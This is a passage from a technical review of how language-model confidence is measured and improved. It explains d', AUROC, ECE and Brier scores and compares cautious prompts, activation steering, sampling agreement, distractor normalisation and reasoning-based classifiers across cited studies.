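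Take a model with 100 wrong and 100 correct answers:

| | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31 | 7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| More cautious | 69 | 31 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Better at recognising errors | 69 | 7 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Both changes raise the number of errors caught from 31 to 69. But a user of the more cautious model has to check 100 flagged answers, 31 of which are correct, while a user of the better model has to check only 76, seven of which are correct.

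If the two curves are normal and equally wide, $d'$ also determines AUROC. A $d'$ of 0 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.5, a $d'$ of 1 to 0.76 and a $d'$ of 2 to 0.92. AUROC requires no assumption about the curves, but it does require a score for each answer. For a model that only answers or abstains, $d'$ can be calculated from just two rates. But if the curves differ in width, moving the threshold changes the measured $d'$ somewhat, even though the model's ability to recognise errors hasn't changed.

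### Prompts that ask for caution

Tong, Xia and colleagues (2025) used these two numbers to test a cautious prompt in *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models*. Each of their 22,831 multiple-choice questions is about an image and has five options, the last of which is always "None of the above". That option is correct for about 15% of the questions. The prompt told the models to be highly cautious and to choose "None of the above" unless the image clearly supported another option.

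In this experiment, a hit means choosing "None of the above" when it is correct, and a false alarm means choosing it when another option is correct. The averages below are for 20 open models.

| | Normal prompt | Cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 25.7% | 37.4% |
| False alarms | 5.2% | 11.2% |
| Accuracy on all questions | 64.7% | 60.6% |
| $d'$ | 1.15 | 1.02 |
| $c$ | 1.27 | 0.86 |

With the prompt, the models chose "None of the above" nearly twice as often, but they didn't get better at identifying when it was correct. Sensitivity ($d'$) fell by more than 0.1 in ten models and rose by that much in only two. In Gemma-3, a typical case, hits rose from 20% to 50% and false alarms from 3% to 16%, so $d'$ barely moved, from 1.06 to 1.00. The small average drop in $d'$ could be a side effect of curves with different widths, so it's safer to conclude that the prompt didn't help recognition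 than that it harmed it.

Tong and colleagues relied on $d'$ for this comparison because a measure that depends on the threshold would have given a more favourable result. One such measure, the average of the hit rate and the share of other questions without a false alarm, rose from 60.3% to 63.1%.

In the paper's comparison with people, five annotators chose "None of the above" on 67.5% of the questions where it was correct, while the best model, Gemini-3-Flash, did so on 52.5%. But the annotators also chose it more often when it was wrong, 7.6% of the time against 3.3%. By the same check, both have a $d'$ of about 1.9, so the human advantage may be mostly a greater willingness to reject the options. The 67.5% figure comes from only 40 responses, too few to settle this.

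Tong and colleagues tested whether models notice when no option fits, which is narrower than noticing their own errors. Kumaran and colleagues came closer to testing the latter. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 questions, each with a correct answer among its four options, and it answered 63.7% correctly when it had to answer them all. When they added an option to abstain and warned GPT-4o that it was "better to be safe than sorry", it abstained on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly.

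Assuming GPT-4o would otherwise have given its original answers, it withheld about 337 correct answers to avoid about 229 errors. Roughly 60% of the withheld answers were correct, not much lower than the share among the answers it gave. These rates correspond to a $d'$ of only about 0.26.

Stating a confidence threshold in the prompt didn't make GPT-4o follow that threshold exactly. Kumaran and colleagues told the model to abstain whenever its confidence was below a given percentage, which they varied from 0 to 100, and compared its choices with its rescaled token probabilities from the first round. On questions where that probability was 80%, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer once the instructed threshold reached about 46%, so it was much more cautious than the instruction required.

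### Prompts that change the tone or the reasoning

A prompt can raise stated confidence without mentioning confidence. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three open models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on eight sets of classification questions. They inserted criticism ("Your last answer was full of mistakes"), praise ("Your last answer was perfect") or nonsense about talking to a toaster before the questions. They also measured how strongly the ratings correlated with the token probabilities of the answers.

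| Text added to the prompt | Average stated confidence | Correlation with token probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.266 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.146 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.130 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 8.65 | 0.178 |
| Request to match token probabilities | 8.40 | 0.223 |

All three kinds of remark, even criticism, raised the model's stated confidence. They also weakened the correlation between its confidence ratings and its own probabilities. Adding the same amount to every rating would not have changed that correlation, so the remarks must have changed some ratings more than others. Asking the model directly to report its probabilities made no significant difference.

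The weaker correlation doesn't prove that the ratings became less useful for finding errors, because token probabilities are an imperfect guide to correctness. Zhang and colleagues don't report an AUROC for these prompts.

The example scores in a prompt also affected the models' ratings. When two worked examples had the same confidence score, the ratings bunched together and correlated less with token probability. Two different but neighbouring values, such as 5 and 6, worked better. Very high example values pushed most ratings to between 8 and 10, which left little room to distinguish one answer from another.

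Some prompts seem to improve the ranking, and those prompts change how the model reasons. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, looked for phrases in models' written reasoning that were associated with a high token probability for the final answer. They then told seven models to avoid the five phrases most strongly associated with high confidence. ECE fell in six of the models, and AUROC rose in six.

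| Model | Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 mini | Normal | 66.0% | 0.285 | 0.509 |
| | Avoid the phrases | 65.4% | 0.128 | 0.711 |
| | Use the phrases | 24.5% | 0.132 | 0.510 |
| Qwen2.5 | Normal | 27.4% | 0.329 | 0.587 |
| | Avoid the phrases | 50.1% | 0.205 | 0.777 |
| | Use the phrases | 29.7% | 0.245 | 0.600 |

Phi-4 mini is the clearest case because its accuracy hardly changed when it avoided the phrases, but its scores went from useless to moderately good at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The comparison is harder to interpret for Qwen2.5 because its accuracy nearly doubled, so the two AUROCs are for quite different sets of answers.

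A new prompt can change how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones because the model writes new reasoning for each question, and the final token probabilities depend on that reasoning. The change in confidence therefore varies from question to question and may correlate with whether the answer is correct.

The explanation based on particular phrases is less certain. Ozaki and colleagues also told the models to use the same phrases more, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell in five of the seven models. For Phi-4 mini, ECE fell almost as much as under the opposite instruction, even though accuracy collapsed. Judged by ECE alone, the two prompts would have looked about equally good for that model.

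### Combining several degrees of caution

*SteerConf* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer the same question five times and state its confidence each time, under instructions that range from very cautious to very confident. Despite its name, the method changes only the prompts, not the network's internal activity. A program then computes a new confidence score from the average of the five confidences, how much they vary, and how often the five answers agree. The program also uses this score to choose which answer to return.

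A simplified version shows how this can change the ranking. Suppose a model states 90% for two different questions under a neutral prompt.

| | Very cautious | Cautious | Neutral | Confident | Very confident | Average | Replies with the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 89% | 5 of 5 |
| Question B | 30% | 60% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 74% | 3 of 5 |

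Subtracting 20 points from both neutral scores would leave the two questions tied at 70%. Multiplying the average confidence by the share of replies that agree gives 89% for question A and 44% for question B. This difference comes from the four non-neutral replies, which show how easily the model's answer and confidence change under pressure.

The new order is better only if wrong answers change more easily than correct ones. A model that gives the same wrong answer with high confidence under all five prompts would still get a high score.

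In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) compared SteerConf with their own method on mathematics problems. SteerConf lowered the ECE of stated confidence from 0.351 to 0.243 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.195 for Qwen2.5-7B, but raised it from 0.149 to 0.463 for Llama-3.1-8B. The Brier score got worse for all three models. The comparison doesn't include AUROC, but these results give no sign that SteerConf improved the ranking of answers by confidence. All three models are fairly small, and SteerConf depends on a model following fine differences in instructions, so larger models might do better.

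### Adding a direction to the network

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without changing its prompt. To build a steering direction, researchers record the list of numbers at one layer on examples that show some behaviour and on examples that don't. They average each group and subtract one average from the other. For confidence, the calculation is

$$\mathbf{v} = \text{average}(\text{high-confidence examples}) - \text{average}(\text{low-confidence examples})$$

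While the model works on a new question, a program adds a multiple of this direction to the activity $\mathbf{r}$ at a chosen layer:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{r}} = \mathbf{r} + \alpha \mathbf{v}$$

If each list had only three numbers and the two averages were (2, 5, 1) and (1, 5, 3), the direction would be (1, 0, −2). Adding half of it to an activity of (0, 4, 2) gives (0.5, 4, 1). A positive $\alpha$ makes the activity more like that of the high-confidence examples, and a negative $\alpha$ does the opposite.

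The later layers respond to this addition differently depending on the question, so the scores shift by different amounts and their order can change. But the added numbers are the same for every question, so they contain no information about whether the current answer is right. Any improvement in the ranking would have to come from how the rest of the network happens to react.

Kumaran and colleagues used this method to test whether confidence causes a model to answer or abstain. They worked with Gemma 3 27B and built the direction from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence examples, sorted by the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. They used only questions the model had answered correctly, so that the direction would reflect confidence and not accuracy. The baseline addition was 3% of the size of the normal activity, and they varied it from half to twice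 that amount.

They then steered the model on 500 other questions. Without steering, it abstained on 28.2% of them.

| | Strongest push towards low confidence | Strongest push towards high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Coverage | 33.5% | 93% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 59.2% | 53.7% |

Steering had a large effect on how often the model answered and a small one on how accurate its answers were. When steered towards low confidence, the model answered a third of the 500 questions and got 59% of those right, or 19.8% of all 500. When it answered nearly all the questions, it got 49.9% of all 500 right. The extra answers covered 59.5% of the questions and were right about 51% of the time.

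We can roughly estimate $d'$ from these results by treating the answers given under the high-confidence push as the full set and counting how many the low-confidence push removed. It removed 68% of the wrong answers and 60% of the correct ones, which gives a $d'$ of about 0.21, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.56. This estimate assumes that steering didn't change which option the model preferred, and it ignores the 7% of questions that the model never answered.

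A separate measurement supports this. Kumaran and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma's activity just before the answer, where they applied the steering. At best, the probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.59, so the activity there held little information about errors for any steering to bring out.

A statistical analysis attributed about 67% of the effect of steering to a change in the model's confidence and 26% to a change in the rule it uses to turn confidence into a decision. This distinction matters for understanding how the network makes its decision, but a user can't tell the two changes apart. Raising every confidence by ten points produces the same answers and abstentions as lowering the threshold for answering by ten points.

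### When ECE falls and the Brier score rises

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) steered stated confidence instead of abstention. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B answered factual questions, then rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. To find the parts of the network that inflate this rating, the researchers took wrong answers with high confidence and replaced each with the right answer in the text the model was rating. They kept the cases where confidence then dropped sharply and traced which parts of the network contributed most to the drop.

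They built a direction for each of the ten strongest parts and subtracted it while the model produced its rating. They used the same directions and the same strength for every question. On PopQA, a collection of 14,267 questions about facts, Llama's scores changed as follows:

| Steering strength | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| 0.3 | 0.338 | 0.287 |
| 0.4 | 0.196 | 0.189 |
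| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| 0.7 | 0.027 | 0.163 |
| 0.8 | 0.031 | 0.163 |

ECE was lowest at a strength of 0.6, where it fell from 0.570 to 0.020. The Brier score was best at 0.5 and then got worse. Zhao and colleagues don't report AUROC, but Murphy's formula for the Brier score (reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty) helps explain why the two measures were best at different strengths.

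Steering changed only the confidence ratings, so the uncertainty term of the Brier score stayed the same. A lower ECE normally means a lower reliability error. If every gap between confidence and accuracy were of average size, this error would have fallen from about 0.004 to 0.0004 between strengths 0.5 and 0.6. The Brier score still rose by 0.015, so resolution must have fallen by about 0.019 under this assumption.

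A useful comparison is a constant guess equal to Llama's accuracy on PopQA, which can be estimated from another result in the paper. Because of its 50% limit, temperature scaling can at best bring the scores of an overconfident, usually wrong model close to 50%. It left an ECE of 0.302 on these questions, which implies an accuracy of about 20%. A constant confidence of 20% would give a Brier score of $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$.

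At strength 0.5, the steered scores were slightly better than a constant confidence score. At 0.6, their Brier score was 0.161, about the same as a constant's. The setting with the lowest ECE seems to have removed nearly all the useful differences between the answers' scores.

Measuring AUROC could still show that this interpretation is wrong. Zhao and colleagues computed ECE with ten bins, each ten points wide. If steering had squeezed all the scores into one bin but left the correct answers scored slightly higher than the wrong ones, the ECE and Brier score would look much the same, and rescaling the scores later could recover the difference.

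The results on other questions are no more encouraging. Qwen answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, so giving every answer 62.5% confidence would produce a Brier score of 0.234. Steering improved Qwen's score from 0.310 to 0.263 at best, which is worse than that constant guess. On NQOpen, a set of questions from Google searches, Qwen was right about a fifth of the time. Its best score with steering was 0.159, close to the 0.16 for a constant guess.

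Zhao and colleagues also compared steering with ordinary rescaling on four combinations of model and question set. Platt scaling reached a lower ECE than their best steering in all four, for example 0.008 against 0.020 for Llama on PopQA. They present steering as a way to understand where overconfidence arises, and don't claim that it outperforms existing calibration methods. One of their control experiments also suggests that the parts of the model they steered respond little to whether an answer is correct.

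### Steering each question by a different amount

Miao and Ungar also steered stated confidence, but they chose the strength separately for each question because they had found two different directions in the network's activity. One predicted how often the model would solve a problem, and the other how much confidence it would state. The two were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, so pushing activity along the confidence direction hardly moves it along the accuracy direction.

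In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy direction separated correct from incorrect answers by 1.88 standard deviations. This is the same kind of quantity as $d'$, and it corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.91 if the scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal variance.

Miao and Ungar's method has two stages. First, a probe reads the network's activity at the end of the question and predicts the share of attempts that the model will get right. They trained the probe on questions that the model had attempted 50 times each. Second, a program picks the steering strength that would, on average, make the model's stated confidence match the probe's prediction. For Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems, the average stated confidence was 29% at a strength of −0.5, 45% without steering and 71% at +0.5. So the program steers at roughly −0.5 when the probe predicts a 30% success rate, and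 at nearly +0.5 when it predicts 70%.

The model states its confidence in a separate run, without solving the problem. When Miao and Ungar steered confidence while the model was also solving the problem, its accuracy dropped.

The results for mathematics problems are below. The Brier scores compare the average stated confidence on a question with the share of 50 attempts that were correct, so they are much lower than Brier scores for single answers.

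| Model | Unsteered: ECE | Unsteered: Brier score | Limit for a fixed shift | Steered: ECE | Steered: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.084 | 0.062 | 0.037 | 0.024 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.159 | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.167 | 0.037 | 0.107 | 0.035 |

The middle column, which isn't from the paper, shows the lowest Brier score that could be reached by shifting all the unsteered confidences by the same amount. Such a shift can lower the score by at most the square of the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and that gap can't be larger than the ECE. For Llama, this gives $0.084 - 0.149^2 = 0.062$.

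Steering question by question did clearly better than this limit for Llama and Mistral, so it did more than lower confidence overall. For Qwen, the difference was negligible. Even for Llama and Mistral, part of the gain could come from narrowing the spread of the scores rather than from better separating correct answers from incorrect ones. AUROC would have measured that separation directly, but Miao and Ungar compare the methods by ECE, Brier score and average error.

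Any improvement in the ranking must come from the probe, which learned from labelled attempts what patterns of activity go with success. Steering then gets the model to write a number close to the probe's prediction. A program that only needs a score could use that prediction directly, so steering is useful mainly when the confidence has to appear in the model's own text.

*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) uses a similar source of information but changes the answers as well as the confidence. It trains a small network as a probe for correctness and uses it to adjust the probabilities of the options in multiple-choice questions. The size and direction of the adjustment depend on the model's activity for that question. Combining the activity of several layers was no better than using a single layer.

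The CORAL researchers report that their method improved accuracy by 10% and ECE by 50% on average across three models with 7 billion parameters. They also report that, without retraining, it improved accuracy by 14% and ECE by 49% on average on four other question sets, including the science test ARC-Challenge.

The higher accuracy is evidence that CORAL adds information about correctness. The model's choice changes only when a different option becomes the most probable, and accuracy rises only if more choices change from wrong to right than from right to wrong. A general push towards caution wouldn't raise accuracy, because it doesn't favour the right option over the others.

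But choosing better among the options of one question is different from ranking answers across questions. A model could correct many of its answers and still be equally confident in its remaining errors. Part of the drop in ECE may also come directly from the higher accuracy, since getting more answers right narrows the gap between an overconfident model's confidence and its accuracy.

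## Adding evidence that the original score lacks

An order-preserving rescaling can't separate two answers that have the same score. Separating them requires more information about each answer, such as whether the model gives the same answer when asked again.

In the earlier example with 20 answers, the model stated 90% for eight answers and got four of them right. Suppose a program asks those eight questions again. The model repeats four of its original answers, three of which are correct, and changes the other four, one of which was correct. The program can now rank the repeated answers above the others. The eight original answers form 16 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, all of which were tied before. The correct answer now ranks higher in nine pairs and lower in one, and six pairs stay tied, so the AUROC of all 20 answers rises from 0.70 to 0.74.

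Murphy's formula gives the size of the gain in general. Take a group that makes up a share $w$ of all answers and has accuracy $q$. If new evidence splits it into a part of size $u$ with accuracy $q_1$ and a part of size $1-u$ with accuracy $q_2$, resolution grows by

$$w \left[ u (q_1 - q)^2 + (1-u)(q_2 - q)^2 \right]$$

In the example, the gain is $0.4 \times 0.25^2 = 0.025$, which raises resolution from 0.035 to 0.060. The gain is zero if both parts are equally accurate. A new signal therefore helps only if it distinguishes between answers that have the same original score, however good it is on its own.

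### Asking the same question again

Agreement across samples helps identify correct answers because a model that has learned a fact usually repeats it, while a model that is guessing tends to guess differently each time. The share of samples that contain an answer is an estimate of how often the model would give it. If the true share is 50%, the estimate is typically off by 35 percentage points with two samples, 16 with ten and 5 with a hundred. More samples reduce this noise, but they can't reveal a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

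In October 2026, Ghosh and colleagues compared agreement across ten samples with stated confidence and with their probe, using five Qwen2.5 models and six sets of factual and mathematical questions. After rescaling, the ECE was 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.043 for agreement and 0.037 for the probe, differences small enough to be due to chance.

Those three figures come from different sets of questions, because many questions lacked a usable score for at least one signal. In a follow-up run, stated confidence was available for 1,166 test questions and agreement for 2,451. The fairer comparison uses only the 842 questions that had all three scores.

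| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement across samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Agreement had twice the resolution of stated confidence, which lowered its Brier score by about 0.032, while its worse calibration raised the score by only about 0.006.

The true advantage of agreement may be larger than the table shows, because Ghosh and colleagues rescaled the scores separately for each combination of model and question set. Separate rescaling gives some resolution even to a signal that never varies within a combination, as in the example with history and medicine questions. Stated confidence seems to have been close to such a signal, since in nine of the ten combinations it never exceeded 50% after rescaling. But agreement needed about ten times as much computation.

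### Two samples and a stated confidence

Repeated sampling takes especially large amounts of computation for reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before each answer. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured how many samples are worth drawing. They tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks and asked for a confidence with every answer. They then took the most common answer and scored it by the average confidence stated with it, by the agreement across samples, and by the mean of those two scores.

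| AUROC | 1 sample | 2 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: stated confidence | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| Mathematics: agreement | – | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| Mathematics: both | – | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| Other sciences: stated confidence | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.783 |
| Other sciences: agreement | – | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| Other sciences: both | – | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
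| Humanities: stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.726 |
| Humanities: agreement | – | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| Humanities: both | – | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.770 |

In all three areas, using both signals with two samples gave a higher average AUROC than using either signal alone with eight. This also held in 14 of the 17 individual tasks. The exceptions were the mathematics competition AIME, the graduate-level science test GPQA Diamond and law. In law, stated confidence was only slightly better than chance, so it added little.

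Two samples do so well because agreement and stated confidence break each other's ties. Agreement between two samples can only be 50% or 100%, so many answers tie, but stated confidence can still rank the answers within each group. If two answers both have an average stated confidence of 90%, the combined score is 95% for the one that came up twice and 70% for the one that came up once.

Further samples added less because the two signals grew more alike. Del and colleagues found that the signals' rank correlation rose with the number of samples and was lowest in mathematics, where combining them helped most. The weights hardly mattered as long as both signals had some weight. Part of the improvement from two samples to eight may have another cause, though. The most common answer can change as samples are added, so the AUROCs in the same row don't all describe the same answers.

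### Rating the rival answers

A model that knows little about a subject may accept almost any answer suggested to it. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) give the example of a model that doesn't know when a person was born and might assign 60% to 1980 and, in a separate session, 60% to 1990, although at most one can be right. On 1,000 trivia questions, they found that a model's total confidence in its own answer and competing answers was higher on average when its own answer was wrong.

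Their method, DINCO (distractor-normalized coherence), uses this total to correct the score. The model first produces an answer and several rivals, using beam search to look for the most probable rivals instead of drawing them at random. The model then rates the answer and each rival in separate prompts, because if it saw them together, it could simply make the ratings add up to 100%.

The program divides the answer's confidence $f_0$ by the total:

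$$f' = \frac{f_0}{\max\left(1,\; f_0 + \sum_i w_i f_i\right)}$$

Here $f_i$ is the confidence in rival $i$ and $w_i$ is a weight, which is 1 for a rival that overlaps with nothing else on the list. If the answer gets 0.9 and two such rivals get 0.8 and 0.7, the result is

$$f' = \frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7} = \frac{0.9}{2.4} = 0.375$$

On another question, the model might also rate its answer 0.9 but rate the rival answers only 0.05 and 0.02. The total is 0.97, which is below the minimum divisor of 1, so the program divides by 1 and the score stays at 0.9. The two answers started with the same confidence and now have very different scores. The minimum keeps the program from raising scores when the model rates every candidate low. Without it, an answer rated 0.2 whose rivals were all rated zero would end up with a score of 1.

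The weights prevent double counting. If the rivals at 0.8 and 0.7 were two wordings of the same claim, each would get a weight of one half and the result would be $0.9 / 1.65 = 0.545$. A small language model sets the weights by judging whether one statement implies or contradicts another. With Qwen3-8B, normalising with the weights raised AUROC from 0.817 to 0.853, but normalising without them lowered it to 0.778.

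DINCO then averages the normalised confidence with agreement across samples. If two of five samples gave the answer in the example, the final score would be $(0.375 + 0.4)/2 \approx 0.39$. Wang and Stengel-Eskin used five rivals and five samples, and compared the result with agreement across ten samples. They normalised P(True), the probability that the model gives to its answer being correct.

| AUROC | P(True) | Agreement, 10 samples | Normalised P(True) | DINCO |
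|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA: Qwen3-8B | 0.817 | 0.785 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| TriviaQA: Qwen3-1.7B | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.806 | 0.835 |
| TriviaQA: Llama-3.2-3B | 0.826 | 0.808 | 0.845 | 0.864 |
| TriviaQA: Gemma-3-4B | 0.702 | 0.713 | 0.791 | 0.817 |
| SimpleQA: GPT-4.1 | 0.644 | 0.750 | 0.729 | 0.786 |
| SimpleQA: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.748 | 0.662 | 0.762 |

DINCO beat both P(True) and agreement in every row. For Qwen3-8B, agreement still did worse than DINCO even with 100 samples. Part of the reason is again that DINCO produces fewer ties. Two randomly chosen answers had different scores 67% of the time with P(True), 83% with agreement across 100 samples and 99.8% with DINCO.

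The probability of the answer's own tokens, which needs no extra model calls, had a slightly higher AUROC than DINCO on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for leading models. Its AUROC was 0.800 for GPT-4.1 and 0.773 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For GPT-4.1 its ECE was 0.263, against 0.089 for DINCO, but rescaling could reduce that gap without changing the order of the answers.

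Services that return only text don't allow beam search or P(True), so Wang and Stengel-Eskin also tested a version in which the model lists the rivals itself and states its confidence in each as a number. For GPT-4.1, this version had a better ECE than agreement across samples (0.161 against 0.220) but a much worse AUROC (0.605 against 0.750), so anyone choosing by ECE would pick the method that is worse at finding errors. Gemini showed the same pattern.

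Normalisation lowers an answer's score only when the model also rates alternative answers as plausible. A wrong answer therefore keeps its high score if the model rates it as very likely and the alternatives as unlikely.

### Following the reasoning towards an answer

The reasoning that a model writes before its answer may also show how clearly the model is moving toward one option. In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 multiple-choice questions without the options and collected four pieces of reasoning for each question. They split each piece into overlapping windows of 30 words, then used an embedding model to turn each window and each withheld option into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning.

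For each option $j$, the program measured the distance $D_j$ between the option and the second-to-last window, averaged over the four texts. It picked the closest option and gave it the score

$$\frac{e^{\beta D_{\text{pick}}}}{\sum_j e^{\beta D_j}}$$

The number $\beta$ came from labelled questions and was around −25. With distances of 0.30, 0.36, 0.38 and 0.40, the closest option scores 0.69. If the second-closest option were at 0.31 instead of 0.36, the closest option's score would drop to 0.50.

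On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, this score had an AUROC of 0.82 for Gemini and 0.75 for Claude. On GPQA Diamond, it had 0.71 for Gemini and 0.75 for Claude. The researchers also combined it with four simpler features, such as how similar the final answers were. On a held-out part of MedQA, the combination reached 0.83 for Gemini and 0.76 for Claude, compared with 0.64 and 0.71 for agreement across ten samples. On GPQA, the combination matched agreement when both methods used four samples.

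The choice of window matters because the last words of a text often repeat the chosen answer. On GPQA, when the program used the last window, closer options were less likely to be correct. When the program measured distances to the model's own answers or reasoning instead of the official options, AUROC on GPQA fell to between 0.32 and 0.48. The method therefore needs a separate list of possible answers, which ordinary questions don't include.

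For open questions, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues had another model propose the possible answers. They also added two more signals, stated confidence and what they call coverage, which is how often the correct answer appeared among the proposals. With four samples, the three signals together had a median AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.71 for agreement across eight samples. The full system was also cheaper than agreement across ten samples. For Claude on MedQA, it cost 2.9 cents per question instead of 6.1.

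That comparison overstates what the system could do in practice, because measuring coverage requires a judge model to check the proposals against the known correct answer, which a user with a new question doesn't have. The results for reasoning geometry alone avoid this problem. When the researchers scored the same answers with both methods, geometry beat agreement by a median of 0.060. In a separate test with a different embedding model, geometry with four samples beat agreement with eight by a median of only 0.027.

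In a statistical test, stated confidence added information beyond geometry and coverage in only 6 of 18 combinations of model, question set and source of proposals. Adding it to geometry alone raised AUROC in nine combinations, left it unchanged in four and lowered it in five. For Claude on MedQA, with Claude also proposing the answers, AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.77. For Llama 3.3 70B on the general test MMLU-Pro, with the same source of proposals, stated confidence was no better than chance and AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.51. A useless signal can lower AUROC because the program has to learn how much weight to give it, here from about 200 questions.

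### Trained classifiers and hedging words

Another way to use the reasoning is to train a classifier on labelled examples. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, collected 347,496 pieces of reasoning from six open models. They trained more than ten kinds of classifier on ten question sets and tested them on six others, covering mathematics, finance, medicine, law and general knowledge. Once trained, such a classifier needs no further samples from the model.

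| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.279 | 0.603 |
| Classifier that reads the text of the reasoning | 0.160 | 0.672 |
| The same, with the order of the steps made explicit | 0.148 | 0.670 |
| Network that reads the model's internal activity step by step | 0.150 | 0.653 |

Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe a persistent trade-off because the method with the best ECE didn't have the best AUROC. The evidence for this is weak, since the two text classifiers differ by 0.002 in AUROC, far less than either varies from model to model. The trade-off isn't inevitable either, because an order-preserving rescaling can lower ECE without changing AUROC.

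In the table, the classifiers cut ECE almost in half but raised AUROC by at most 0.07. More complex designs didn't reliably do better than simple ones, which suggests that the inputs contained too little information about correctness. Agreement among several answers to the same question might have done better, but the researchers left it out because generating that many long answers would have taken too much computation.

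Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, also found that good calibration doesn't guarantee a good ranking of errors. They tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro and had a separate model rate how much doubt each response expressed through words such as "probably" and "might". This took one extra call per answer and generally gave a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than the models' stated numerical confidence or token probabilities. In small models, however, some of the gain came from badly formed responses. The rating model tended to mark these as doubtful, and many were wrong.

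### Reading the digits behind the stated number

Some additional evidence requires no further calls to the model. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) found that Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence values across a set of classification questions, and more than half of its scores were exactly 95%. But the model also assigns a probability to every digit it could have written in the score, and those probabilities differ from answer to answer.

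Their method replaces each written digit with the average of all possible digits, weighted by their probabilities:

$$C = \frac{1}{100} \left[ 10 \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \, P(\text{tens} = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \, P(\text{units} = d) \right]$$

Suppose the model writes "95%" for two answers. For answer A, the tens digit had a 70% probability of being 9 and a 30% probability of being 8. For answer B, those probabilities were 99% and 1%. For both answers, the units digit had an 80% probability of being 5 and a 20% probability of being 0. The new score is $(87 + 4)/100 = 91\%$ for A and $(89.9 + 4)/100 = 93.9\%$ for B, so B now ranks above A.

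The formula is an approximation because the probabilities of the units digit depend on the tens digit before it, and public interfaces return them only for the tens digit that the model wrote. Merdjanovska and colleagues consider this acceptable because the tens digit affects the result far more. Wang and colleagues avoid the issue by having the model write a single digit after "0." and taking the midpoint of each tenth, so a 9 counts as 0.95.

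Merdjanovska and colleagues report the benefit as a rise of 2.3 points in the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which shows how accurate the remaining answers are as a program discards more of the lowest-scoring ones. Digit weighting had the best result of the methods they compared.

Finer scores don't always contain better information, though. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) tested both the written number and the weighted digits in two training methods. Across four comparisons, switching to weighted digits changed AUROC by between −0.036 and +0.010.

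### Before and after solving the problem

A model's finished answer is evidence about whether it could solve the problem. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after answering. Each model first saw only the question and was told to estimate its chance of solving it without trying to. It then answered the question in a new prompt. In a third prompt, it saw the question with its own answer and estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

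| Model and questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4: trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4: mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4: logic puzzles | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude: trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude: mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
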